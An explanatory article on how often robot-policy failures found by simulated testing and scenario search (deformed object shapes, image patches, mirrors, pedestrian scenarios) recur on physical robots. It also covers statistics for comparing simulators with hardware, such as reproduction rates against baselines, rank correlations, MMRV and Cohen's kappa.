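# Reproducing robot policy failures found in simulation on physical hardware

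## What it means for a simulated failure to recur on a robot

Reproducing a simulated robot failure on hardware means physically recreating a situation in which a robot's controller failed in simulation and checking whether it fails again. The question arises because developers do much of their testing in simulation. Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), and about 85% had used a simulator for testing. Some complained that simulators behave unlike the real world, and some that a simulation does not run the same way twice.

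Testing in simulation takes less time and labor than testing on hardware. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,294 simulated tests of a self-driving car meeting a hesitant pedestrian. On the test track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the same scene and another half day to complete some 25 runs. A developer can therefore easily have a long list of simulated failures but time to check only a handful on hardware. Some of these failures will come from real weaknesses in the controller, but others will come from faults in the simulator, and retraining the robot to avoid those is wasted work.

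### The parts of a simulated test

A *policy* is the learned controller that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on models already trained on images and text. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes a VLA as taking in the current images, robot state and instruction, and outputting a short chunk of future actions. The robot may carry out only the first few of these actions before the policy computes a new chunk from new observations.

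In Place Can Basket, a task in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed robot must put a can into a basket. A *scenario* is one setting of everything the tester controls: the positions of the can and the basket, the lighting, the weight of the can and the wording of the instruction. The *physics simulator* advances the simulated world in steps of 4 milliseconds, computing at each step which bodies touch and how they move. Each policy action spans tens of these steps. A *success check* is a short script that determines from the state of the simulated world whether the task is done. The run ends when the check passes or the policy has used all its allowed actions. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) describes the same parts in software-testing terms: a subject, an environment, a task and an "oracle",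 which is the check.

On a real table, a script can't look up where the can is, so a person usually does the scoring. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes physical trials of a task similar to the can task, in which a low-cost arm puts a green ball into a basket. The ball had to be in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point counted as a failure. Even with this simple rule, the recordings contradicted the operator's score sheet in 27 of 1,340 runs.

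Some failures recorded in simulation are *simulator artifacts*, events that the simulator's own error caused and that have no physical counterpart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Place Can Basket in which the policy put the can in the basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. Staging the scene on a real table, however carefully, will not reproduce this failure.

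Developers can look for failures with a *scenario search*, an algorithm that finds scenarios in which the policy does badly, rather than wait for them to turn up in random scenarios. The algorithm simulates a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the worst results, varies them and repeats. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) applies this method to object shapes. Its program bends a 3D model of an object, such as a USB plug, at a few chosen points, simulates the policy on each new shape from many starting poses, and creates the next batch from the shapes with the lowest success rates. For the can task, a similar search might vary the basket's position or the can's width. Each failure the search finds is a *candidate failure* until someone has tried it on the robot.

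### Two failure probabilities for every scenario

The same policy can drop a can in the basket on one run and on the floor on the next, with nothing in the scenario changed. One reason is that many policies draw random numbers as they choose actions. *Retriever* (2026) treats such a policy as a fixed rule plus a stream of random draws. With the same draws, the policy repeats itself, apart from small differences in the order in which graphics processors add numbers. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) measures the effect of these draws in simulated picking tasks for two arms. Across 31 runs from one starting scene, the paths spread 1.6 cm around their average when the policy drew fresh random numbers, and 0.4 cm when it used the same ones every time, so most of the variation came from the policy and a little from the simulator. At least 98% of those runs succeeded, so the variation did little or no harm there,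 but it could well decide the outcome where a grasp has only a few millimetres to spare. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) adds that a policy can often produce a successful sequence of actions that a single run happens not to draw.

Results on hardware vary too. *CLIFT* (2026) notes that nobody can reset a physical scene to an identical state, and that small differences in object placement, light or wear can change how hard the task is. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten placements, the number of successes differed by two on average.

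Each scenario x therefore has two failure probabilities: p_sim(x), the chance that the policy fails in one simulated run, and p_real(x), the chance that it fails in one run on the robot. A single run is not enough to estimate either. *MANIGUARD* (2026) is a rare case with enough runs to estimate both. The VLA π0.5 attempted one fixed cluttered scene 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the robot, failing 6 and 4 times respectively. The estimates are 0.20 and 0.13, but 30 runs on each side are too few to show that the true probabilities differ. If this scene had instead been tested with one *paired trial*, a single run in simulation and a single run on the robot, the two outcomes would disagree about 28% of the time at those rates. If the simulated run had failed, the physical run would have succeeded about 87% of the time. The failure would then have seemed not to recur, but neither this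 nor the disagreement would be evidence against the simulator.

Recurrence is thus a claim about p_real(x). A *confirmed failure* is a candidate whose failure rate on the real robot meets a criterion that the tester fixed before the trials. Otherwise, the tester could choose a threshold that gives the result they want. For the plug-insertion policy, Goel and colleagues printed two of the shapes that their search had found and tested each 40 times on a robot arm. The policy had failed on them 75% and 55% of the time in simulation, and it failed 77.5% and 45% of the time on the arm. Both shapes are confirmed failures if the criterion is failing at least a third of the time, but only the first is if the criterion is at least half.

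Simulated and real outcomes can differ for several reasons. The simulated physics may be wrong. In *SO-101 Bench*, which pairs a low-cost arm with a *digital twin* (a simulated copy of that robot and its workspace), Hickok (2026) found that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. The geometry may also be wrong, and in the same twin many of the larger objects were only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. Rendering can mislead a policy that works from images, and Fremont and colleagues list synthetic images and thinner laser-scanner data among the possible causes. The robot itself can contribute, and *RoboDojo* (2026) lists calibration errors, motor delays and drift that builds up over a run. Unlike these causes, chance can make the outcomes differ even when p_sim(x) and p_real(x) are equal.

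### Three strengths of recurrence

Suppose that in simulation the can slips out of the gripper on its way to the basket. The strongest claim is that the real robot, given the same placement, fails *in the same way*, by letting the can slip. A weaker claim is that the real robot fails in the *same scenario* for any reason, such as reaching for a bottle instead. An even weaker claim is that the *same kind of condition* is hard in both settings. For example, wide cans might cause failures both in simulation and on the real robot, even if no particular placement fails in both.

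Evidence of the last kind is the easiest to collect. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that mirrors in the scene hurt policies' performance in simulation, and then tests two policies on a physical arm. π0.5's success rate over four tasks fell from 77.5% without mirrors to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. This is good evidence that mirrors are a real hazard for the policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy would fail again in a physical copy of any one simulated scene.

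A physical run can also fail where simulation predicted a failure, but for a different reason. One of the pedestrian scenarios that Fremont and colleagues tested on the track had been unsafe in simulation, and the car behaved unsafely in two of its four track runs. In one run, the car hit the dummy pedestrian after failing to detect it for at least a second. In the other, the likely cause was the planning software, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Counted by scenario, both runs are recurrences, but repairing the vision system would have addressed only the first.

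The mix of failures can differ between simulation and hardware. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) compares two-armed box handling in both settings. The hardware policy had much more trouble pushing the box, which was slim, light and easy to topple, and dropped boxes accounted for far less of its failure rate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a closer match. A learned video model predicted unsafe behaviours, such as a gripper touching a person's hand while reaching for a block, and the predicted behaviours appeared again in trials with real props.

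Hickok measured all three strengths on one set of tasks. One version of the VLA GR00T N1.6 was trained on real demonstrations and ran on the physical arm, while another was trained on simulated demonstrations and ran in the twin. Across 15 combinations of task and object novelty, the two versions' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Matched individual episodes had the same outcome 66% of the time. Where both versions failed, the type of failure (wrong object, bad grasp or bad placement) agreed in only 47% of cases, not far above chance. Not all of the disagreement can be attributed to the simulator, because the two versions had different training and the object positions did not match exactly. Still, agreement fell as the claim got more specific, and the same is likely elsewhere.

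How closely a failure on the robot must match the simulated one depends on what the developer will use the result for. Knowing that mirrored tables are hard for the policy is enough to keep the robot away from them. Repairing the policy requires knowing the cause, since practice at gripping slippery cans does not help a robot that picks up the wrong object. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore calls for validation at a clearly defined unit and for checks on failure types as well as on scores and rankings.

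### Counting outcomes against a baseline

Every paired trial falls into one of four cells. Hickok also ran five policies, with the same weights in both worlds, once each on 45 layouts in the twin and on the arm, which makes 225 pairs. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Robot fails | Robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation fails** | 89 (the failure recurs) | 10 (the failure does not recur) |
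| **Simulation succeeds** | 57 (missed failure) | 69 (both succeed) |

The *reproduction rate* is the share of physically tested candidates that are confirmed on the robot. It uses only the top row, and if one failed run counts as confirmation, it is 89 out of 99, or 90%. A *missed failure* is a scenario in which the robot fails but the simulation succeeds. There are 57 here, or 39% of all failures on the robot. The *baseline failure rate* is how often the same policy fails on the robot in ordinary or randomly drawn scenarios. These layouts were not chosen by a search, so the left-hand column gives a baseline of 146 failures in 225 runs, or 65%.

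How to interpret the 90% depends on that baseline. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a search returns 50 placements of can and basket in which the simulated policy failed, and the robot fails in 30 of them, a reproduction rate of 60%. If the robot fails in 60% of all placements, 50 random placements would also produce about 30 failures, so the search has no advantage over random selection. If the robot fails in only 5% of all placements, 50 random ones would produce two or three failures, and the search finds failures at twelve times the random rate.

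A stricter criterion does not remove the problem. Suppose a candidate counts as confirmed when the robot fails at least three of five trials. A robot that fails 60% of the time wherever the can stands will meet that criterion in about 68% of placements, however they are chosen. A robot that fails 5% of the time everywhere will meet it in about one in a thousand. A fair test therefore compares the share of candidates confirmed with the share of ordinary scenarios that would meet the same criterion.

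The real data also show this effect. Pooling the five policies makes the simulator look more predictive than it is, because a weak policy fails on nearly every layout both in simulation and on the arm. The weakest of the five, a VLA called MolmoAct2, failed on the arm in all 34 layouts that it had failed in simulation, a reproduction rate of 100%. But it failed 38 of the 45 layouts overall, so a layout picked at random would have produced a failure 84% of the time. The strongest system, a language-model agent that hands grasping to a learned policy, failed 7 layouts in simulation and 6 of those on the arm, a rate of 86% against a baseline of 36%. Seven layouts is a very small sample, but this rate is more informative than MolmoAct2's because it is much further above its baseline.

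A team that tests only its candidates on the robot fills in only the top row of the table. It can report a reproduction rate, but it can't tell how often the robot fails elsewhere or how many failures the simulator missed. Goel and colleagues ran the ordinary plug, which the policy was trained on, on the same arm as a baseline. The policy failed 10% of the time with that plug, compared with 77.5% and 45% for the two printed shapes, so both shapes were far harder.

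## How often failures found in simulation have recurred in physical tests

Few teams have recreated failures found by a simulated search on a real robot and counted how many recurred. The clearest example in manipulation is the object-shape search by Goel and colleagues. They tested four of the shapes it found on real robot arms, and the policies did much worse with all four than with the original objects. Other teams have tested predictions about lighting, mirrors, pedestrians and camera noise. Most of the results suggest that failures found in simulation do recur on hardware, but the teams tested few candidate failures and usually chose them by hand.

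### Object shapes found by search

Goel and colleagues start from a mesh, a model of an object's surface built from small triangles. Some corner points of these triangles act as *handles*, which the search moves, and others as *anchors*, which stay put. Moving a handle on its own would pull a spike out of the surface, so the program spreads the change over the triangles around it. It gives every triangle a matrix that prescribes how to stretch and turn it. Writing J for all these matrices together, it finds the corner positions V that minimise

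‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KV − T‖²

The first term is small when the triangles stretch and turn as prescribed (L, ∇ and A come from the original mesh). The second term is small when the anchors, which K selects, stay at their fixed positions T. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program then adjusts J until the handles reach the positions the search proposed. The result is a smooth bulge or taper that leaves a reshaped plug recognizable.

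The search needs only the policy's simulated success rate, not its internals. In each round it changes a random subset of the handles, so it can vary one part of a combination that already causes failures while keeping the rest. Goel and colleagues ran it against Contact-GraspNet, a model that proposes grasps, on 22 household objects. The worst shape for each object lowered simulated success by 76% on average, relative to the original. They call a shape catastrophic if it cuts the success rate by at least half.

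The physical tests used a printed mustard bottle and screwdriver, as well as printed versions of the two reshaped USB plugs. The arm inserted the reshaped plugs in 22.5% and 55% of attempts, compared with 90% for the ordinary plug, starting each attempt from a different pose. In 20 grasps per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for the mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 grasps.

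Three of the four shapes meet the rule for a catastrophic shape in the hardware results. The exception is the plug with 55% success, which is more than half the ordinary plug's 90%. In simulation, the same plug met the rule, with 45% success against 96% for the ordinary plug.

These trials compared reshaped objects only with the originals, so they do not measure how much the search itself contributed. A real gripper might also do badly with randomly deformed objects. In simulation, the worst random deformation of each object lowered grasp success by 65%, nearly as much as the 76% drop from the search. Printing a few randomly deformed bottles would have tested whether the search keeps its advantage on hardware.

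The four shapes also cover only part of what the search returned. Goel and colleagues also ran the search on a drawer-opening policy and a second insertion policy, which works from 3D points, but tested neither on a robot. They printed two of the 22 household objects. They warn that success on a task with millimetre tolerances does not guarantee that failures will transfer for every task and object.

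The search takes hours per object. Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), adds CrashGen, a generative model that learns from the search's past results and proposes a damaging deformation in seconds. CrashGen produced failure-causing shapes for more than 80% of the objects it had not seen in training, but those failures were checked only in simulation. The physical result reported in the thesis's abstract is that retraining with CrashGen's shapes raised real grasp success on new objects by up to 30% over training on the original shapes alone. This is indirect evidence that the shapes expose a real weakness, but it doesn't show how many of them would make the real robot fail, and any extra variety in the training shapes might have helped as much.

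*Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimises the surface texture of a cube or cylinder in simulation so that the object's presence misleads a camera-based policy, then tests physical copies with a real robot. The copies also misled the policy, though slightly less effectively, which the paper attributes to lighting, shadows and print quality.

### Whole conditions instead of single scenarios

Some predictions concern a type of condition, such as blue lighting, rather than a particular scene. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict how much such a change will reduce a policy's performance without simulating the robot. Its program, RoboART, edits photographs from the robot's ordinary operation. An image generator makes four attempts at each edit, such as adding a black bin beside the work area, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects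 them all.

RoboART then feeds each edited photograph to the policy and records the policy's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers. If this list is far from those of the most similar ordinary photographs, the edited photograph counts as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the distance threshold so that about 35% of ordinary photographs exceed it, which matches the policy's known failure rate in ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of its photographs that are not anomalies. If 60 out of 100 photographs with blue lighting were anomalies, the predicted success rate would be 40%.

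*Predictive Red Teaming* tested RoboART's predictions on a robot arm picking up blocks, toys, cans and artificial fruit. Two policies each made at least 20 attempts in each of twelve conditions, for more than 500 trials in all. Three conditions changed the colour of the light, three changed the colour of the table, four added an object, one put a person near the table, and one changed the table's height. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and real order of the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 would mean identical orders. For the policy with the smaller error, RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do the most harm, changing the colour of the light or table would do a moderate amount, and adding objects or a person would do little.

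Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. If a policy succeeds half the time, a success rate measured over 20 trials is off by about 0.09 on average, so their explanation fits the error of 0.10, but 0.19 is about twice that average. The image editing may not be the main cause. When the team ran the same detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, though it had only a fifth as many photographs.

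The twelve conditions include some that RoboART predicted to be nearly harmless, so these trials could expose missed failures as well as false alarms, unlike the trials of the four printed shapes, which could expose only false alarms. To calculate a reproduction rate rather than an average error, a tester would have to decide how large a predicted drop makes a condition a candidate and how large a real drop confirms it. The result is too coarse for some uses, because knowing that blue light is harmful does not identify an object placement at which the policy fails.

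People can also come up with hard conditions without a search, as in the mirror experiments of *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*. Two policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, attempted four tasks on a real arm from five layouts, twice per layout, for a total of 40 trials per policy in each condition. FastWAM's success rate dropped, as π0.5's did in the results already described, from 60% without mirrors to 30% with an upright mirror and 10% on a mirrored tabletop. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten attempts without mirrors and in none on the mirrored tabletop, but π0.5 still placed produce correctly on the mirrored tabletop in six of ten.

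The simulated and physical results agree on the direction of the effect and partly on its severity. The mirrored tabletop was worse than one upright mirror for both policies tested on the physical arm, π0.5 and FastWAM, and for four of the five policies tested in simulation. No policy was tested in both settings.

The mirror experiments also give a point of comparison for searches. π0.5's success rate fell by 50 percentage points on the mirrored tabletop, and Contact-GraspNet's fell by the same amount on the reshaped mustard bottle. The robots and tasks differ, so the equal drops mean little in themselves, but evidently a tester can cause a steep drop on hardware without a search. A search is worth running only if it finds failures that a sensible tester would not have thought of, or finds the same failures with less effort. None of these hardware trials compares a search with a tester's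 own ideas.

### Vehicles and walking robots

In an early driving study, Fremont and colleagues repeated two simulated failures on a track, four times each. Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) were unsafe, two for one failure and three for the other. They counted a simulated run as unsafe if a pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which happened in about 2% of the simulated tests. They also tested three safe scenarios with settings close to a failure's on the track, and two that were safe by a wide margin.

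The other five scenarios had one unsafe run in 15, so the simulation identified more dangerous situations. But two scenarios are too few to estimate a reproduction rate. The team did not test another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian sets off late, because they were hard to stage with the track equipment.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, come closest to testing a sample of a search's results. A neural network steers their small rover around a track using camera images. The search looks for patches of noise that change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It scores every set of patches on 51 varied images, so that a set cannot succeed by working on only one image. It also favours the parts of the image that most influence the steering.

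The search returned 600 sets of patches, and the team tested 60 of them on a real rover, selected by rule rather than at random. Thirty had made the simulated rover leave its track: the ten quickest to do so, the ten slowest and ten in between. The other thirty had not, and the team chose these to cover low, medium and high numbers of altered pixels.

Sohail and colleagues compared each of the two simulated runs in a set with the set's one real run, for 120 comparisons in total. The real rover left the track in 58 of the 61 comparisons (95%) in which the simulated rover did, and in 28 of the 59 (47%) in which the simulated rover stayed on. Failure times in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.62.

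This reproduction rate should also be read against the rover's overall failure rate. The real rover left the track in 43 of its 60 runs, or 72%, so a run picked without regard to the simulation results would usually have been a failure too. The real track was also harder. It was U-shaped, with tighter turns, and kept the rover near the edge for more of the lap, while the simulated track was a large oval with long straights. A harder track is likely to raise both the reproduction rate and the number of real failures not found in simulation, whatever the quality of the simulator. Because the patches are changes to pixels, the team did not have to build an object or scene that might differ from the simulated one.

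The patches mattered, since the team required the rover to complete two clean laps without them after every recharge. The gap between 95% and 47% also shows that the simulation helped identify the worst patches. But the 95% comes from one rover, one network and a kind of candidate that is unusually easy to transfer.

Other image changes have transferred much less well. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with its digital twin, using three lane-keeping networks and 642 simulations. Some runs used ordinary image corruptions, and others used adversarial examples, which are image changes computed to mislead the network. Corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in simulation. Adversarial examples were much more effective in simulation, and the failures they caused there did not correlate with those on the physical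 car. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testing adversarial attacks in simulation overestimates the number of real failures.

For walking robots, the evidence is mostly demonstrations. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over. The network can falsify the robot's tilt readings, issue awkward speed commands and push the body or feet. Training penalizes it for every moment that the robot has not failed. It also penalizes abrupt changes in the interference, because real sensor errors do not reverse at every step. One of the controllers they attacked had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground spaces. Shi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on the real robot, but without the pushes, because they could control those forces only in simulation.

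There is even less evidence for humanoid robots. *OneSteer* (2026) ranks 7,884 motion clips by how likely a humanoid controller is to fail at them, and reports that 91% of the top 2% are "real failures". But the labels appear to come from simulated runs, so this is not a rate of recurrence on hardware. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid Digit fell when it tried to walk backwards on hardware, and the team found no simulator settings that reproduced the fall. A search in that simulator would probably have missed this failure.

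Industrial users may trust simulated failures without having measured how often they recur in physical tests. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a search tool called Surrealist at ANYbotics, the company that makes the ANYmal robot. Surrealist moves, resizes and turns obstacles to make the simulated robot pass as close to them as possible. From five starting layouts, such as a narrow corridor, it generated 429 tests. An experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of them, and a newer program completed 71.2%.

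The company then used the tool on its own software for six months, and eight engineers answered a survey. They gave the tests an average of 4.3 out of 5 for realism and relevance. Half had no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest had only marginal concern. One engineer wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist".

This remark concerns real failures that had already turned up in simulation, so it is evidence that the search missed little. It doesn't indicate how many simulated failures would happen on the robot, and the study didn't measure that rate. Field tests also revealed two new types of failure that the search had missed, and the company then asked for simulated tests aimed at them. Five of the eight engineers knew the tool only from presentations and discussions, and one recommended retesting on the real robot anyway.

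### How the choice of candidates affects the rates

Simulated failures have recurred on ANYmal, and unsafe behaviours that the Veo video model predicted have recurred with real props, but demonstrations like these don't give a reproduction rate. Among the searches and simulated tests above, Goel and colleagues provide four candidates, Fremont and colleagues two, and Sohail and colleagues thirty.

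Even if the four printed shapes had been drawn at random from the search's output, they would be too few to estimate the reproduction rate precisely. A true rate of 40% would still produce four recurrences out of four about 3% of the time, so the result would be evidence against rates much below 40% but could hardly distinguish 60% from 95%.

A more serious limitation is that the shapes were not chosen at random. Developers have good reasons to be selective, because they need an object that a printer can make, a pedestrian that the track equipment can move and a failure that will not damage the robot. But the failures that are easiest to set up physically may also be those that the simulator models best. Suppose a search returns 100 candidates. Thirty involve rigid objects that are easy to print, and 90% of these recur in physical tests. The other seventy involve soft packaging or spilled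 liquid, and 20% of these recur. The search's overall reproduction rate is 41%, but a team that tests only the printable candidates will measure about 90%.

Publication may add to the effect. If a team's candidate failures do not recur in physical tests, the team may attribute this to the simulator, repair it and search again, then report only the later candidates. Nothing in these papers indicates that this happened, but a reader cannot rule it out without a list of every candidate the team tried.

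None of these teams chose its candidates purely at random from the full search results. Sohail and colleagues came closest by using a fixed selection rule. Hickok avoided hand-picking by running every layout, but those layouts did not come from a search. A stronger test would choose candidates at random from the full search results and give them the same number of physical runs as a matching set of ordinary scenarios.

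Averaging the published figures would not make up for this, because they measure different things. The 62.5% is a share of track runs, the 95% is a share of comparisons that use each real run twice, and the plug results are failure rates for single shapes. Comparisons within each study are more useful because they use the same robot and the same definition of failure. Percentages in the table are failure rates on the real robot.

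| Study | Source of the candidates | Hardware trials | Failures on the robot | Comparison on the same robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, plug insertion | Search over object shapes | 2 shapes, 40 runs each | 77.5% and 45% | 10% with the ordinary plug |
| Goel and colleagues, grasping | Search over object shapes | 2 shapes, 20 runs each | 70% (bottle) and 65% (screwdriver) | 20% and 10% with the original objects |
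| *Predictive Red Teaming* | Edited photographs of hand-picked conditions | 12 conditions, 2 policies, at least 20 runs each | Predicted success rates off by 0.10 and 0.19 on average | About 35% in ordinary conditions |
| *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* | Hand-designed conditions | 2 mirror conditions, 2 policies, 40 runs each | π0.5: 47.5% and 72.5%; FastWAM: 70% and 90% | π0.5: 22.5%; FastWAM: 40% without mirrors |
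| Fremont and colleagues | Simulated tests sampled from set ranges | 2 failing scenarios, 8 runs | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs in scenarios that were safe in simulation |
| Sohail and colleagues | Search over image patches | 60 sets of patches, 1 run each | 58 of 61 comparisons | 28 of 59 comparisons where the simulated rover stayed on the track |
| Hickok | Every layout, no search | 225 paired trials | 89 of 99 simulated failures | 146 of all 225 trials |
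| Khatiri and colleagues | Search over obstacles | No paired trials | No rate measured | None |

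## Measuring how well a simulator agrees with the robot

Before relying on a scenario search, a developer should check that the simulator and the robot agree on ordinary scenarios by running the same policies in both. The developer can compare each policy's overall success rate or the outcomes of individual paired trials. Published validations often report only success rates, but individual outcomes matter more for a search because it returns particular scenarios.

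### Comparing success rates

Let S_i be the simulated success rate of policy i and R_i its real success rate, with averages S̄ and R̄ over N policies. The *Pearson correlation* is

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √(Σ(S_i − S̄)² · Σ(R_i − R̄)²)

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the points (S_i, R_i) follow a rising straight line, where S_i and R_i are policy i's success rates in simulation and on the robot. A perfect fit gives r = 1. A constant error does not lower r. If a simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points, r would still be 1.

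The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates. It measures how well simulation puts the policies in the right order, regardless of how far apart their success rates are.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out a weakness that the two share. When several policies have similar real success rates, random variation in the trials can change either correlation a great deal. They therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which weights each ordering mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

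MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[(S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)]

The last factor is 1 when simulation and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages these over the policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%. If simulation swaps the second and third, the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the first and second, the MMRV is about 0.13. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is far worse for a developer.

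MMRV does not measure how wrong the simulated scores are. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the robot, but 37.5% and 73.75% of the time in simulation. The MMRV for that pair is only 0.05 because the real success rates differ by 5 points, even though the worse policy led by 36 points in simulation.

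Li and colleagues wanted to show developers whether a change improves a policy, and they state that they were not trying to reproduce a policy's real behaviour exactly. These three measures suit that purpose, but a scenario search needs more because none of them depends on which scenarios the policy failed in.

### Comparing individual outcomes

Suppose three policies attempt the can task from ten placements, numbered from left to right across the table. In simulation, a rendering error hides the can on the left side, so policy A fails at placements 1 and 2, policy B at 1 to 4, and policy C at 1 to 5. On the robot, a calibration error makes the arm miss on the right side, so A fails at 9 and 10, B at 7 to 10, and C at 6 to 10. The success rates are 80%, 60% and 50% in both settings, so both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. Yet no policy fails at the same placement in both settings. A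 developer could use this simulator to choose the best policy, A, but a search for failures in it would find only failures caused by the rendering error.

The problem is visible in *episode-level agreement*, the share of paired trials with the same outcome, which is 60% for A, 20% for B and zero for C.

*SceneRig* (2026) reports an example of high correlation with poor agreement. Two policies attempted five tasks in simulated reconstructions of 100 real episodes. In scenes built by a tool called SimFoundry, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.84 across the ten policy-task pairs, but only 54% of individual outcomes matched. In SceneRig's own reconstructions, the correlation was 0.92 and 69% of outcomes matched.

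Some agreement arises by chance, especially when a policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if simulated and real outcomes were unrelated but each kept its own success rate. In the SimFoundry scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of simulated episodes and 66% of real ones, so p_e was 51%. The observed agreement was 48%, which gives a κ of −0.07, so the simulated outcome of an episode did not help predict the real one.

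Even a perfect simulator would not reach 100% agreement with the robot, because a policy may fail in only some runs of a scenario. A developer can find a realistic target by running some scenarios twice on the robot and counting how often the two outcomes match.

### Five policies on 45 matched layouts

Hickok's SO-101 Bench, the source of the 225 paired trials in the four-cell table above, shows how much these measures can differ for the same simulator. Four of the five policies were VLAs, and the fifth was the language-model agent that uses one of them, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. None had trained on real data from the test setup. The 45 layouts covered five kinds of task, with familiar objects, new objects of familiar kinds, and new kinds of object. To match the positions, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the real overhead camera's view and placed the real objects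 to fit them.

The twin ranks the policies in the same order as the robot, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and an MMRV of 0.000. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. However, the order of the lower-ranked policies depends on very few runs. GR00T N1.7, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 succeeded on the robot in 11, 8 and 7 out of 45 runs each, so the last two could have switched places if two runs had ended differently. Hickok's 95% confidence interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169, and giving partial credit in the four-object task lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.90.

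The success rates themselves are much less accurate. Simulation overstated every policy's success, by 9 percentage points for MolmoAct2, 13 for Galaxea 0.5, 20 for the agent, and 31 for GR00T N1.7 and π0.5.

Hickok published the number of successes in each setting and the number of matching outcomes, which is enough to work out how many simulated failures recurred. The agent, for example, succeeded 38 times in simulation and 29 times on the robot, and 34 of its 45 outcomes matched. Of the 11 that did not match, simulation must have been too optimistic in 10 and too pessimistic in one, because that is the only split that gives simulation nine more successes. The agent failed seven times in simulation, so six of those failures recurred. The same steps give the other rows:

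| Policy | Successes, simulation / robot | Matching outcomes | Simulated failures that recurred | Failure rate on the robot | Robot failures also seen in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 38 / 29 | 34 of 45 | 6 of 7 (86%) | 36% | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 / 24 | 29 of 45 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 47% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 / 11 | 25 of 45 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 76% | 17 of 34 (50%) |
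| π0.5 | 22 / 8 | 29 of 45 | 22 of 23 (96%) | 82% | 22 of 37 (59%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 / 7 | 41 of 45 | 34 of 34 (100%) | 84% | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| All five | 126 / 79 | 158 of 225 | 89 of 99 (90%) | 65% | 89 of 146 (61%) |

The bottom row suggests that a simulated failure raises the chance of a real one from 65% to 90%. Much of this increase comes from pooling weak and strong policies. If each policy's simulated failures had recurred on the robot only at that policy's overall failure rate there, 73% of them would still have recurred.

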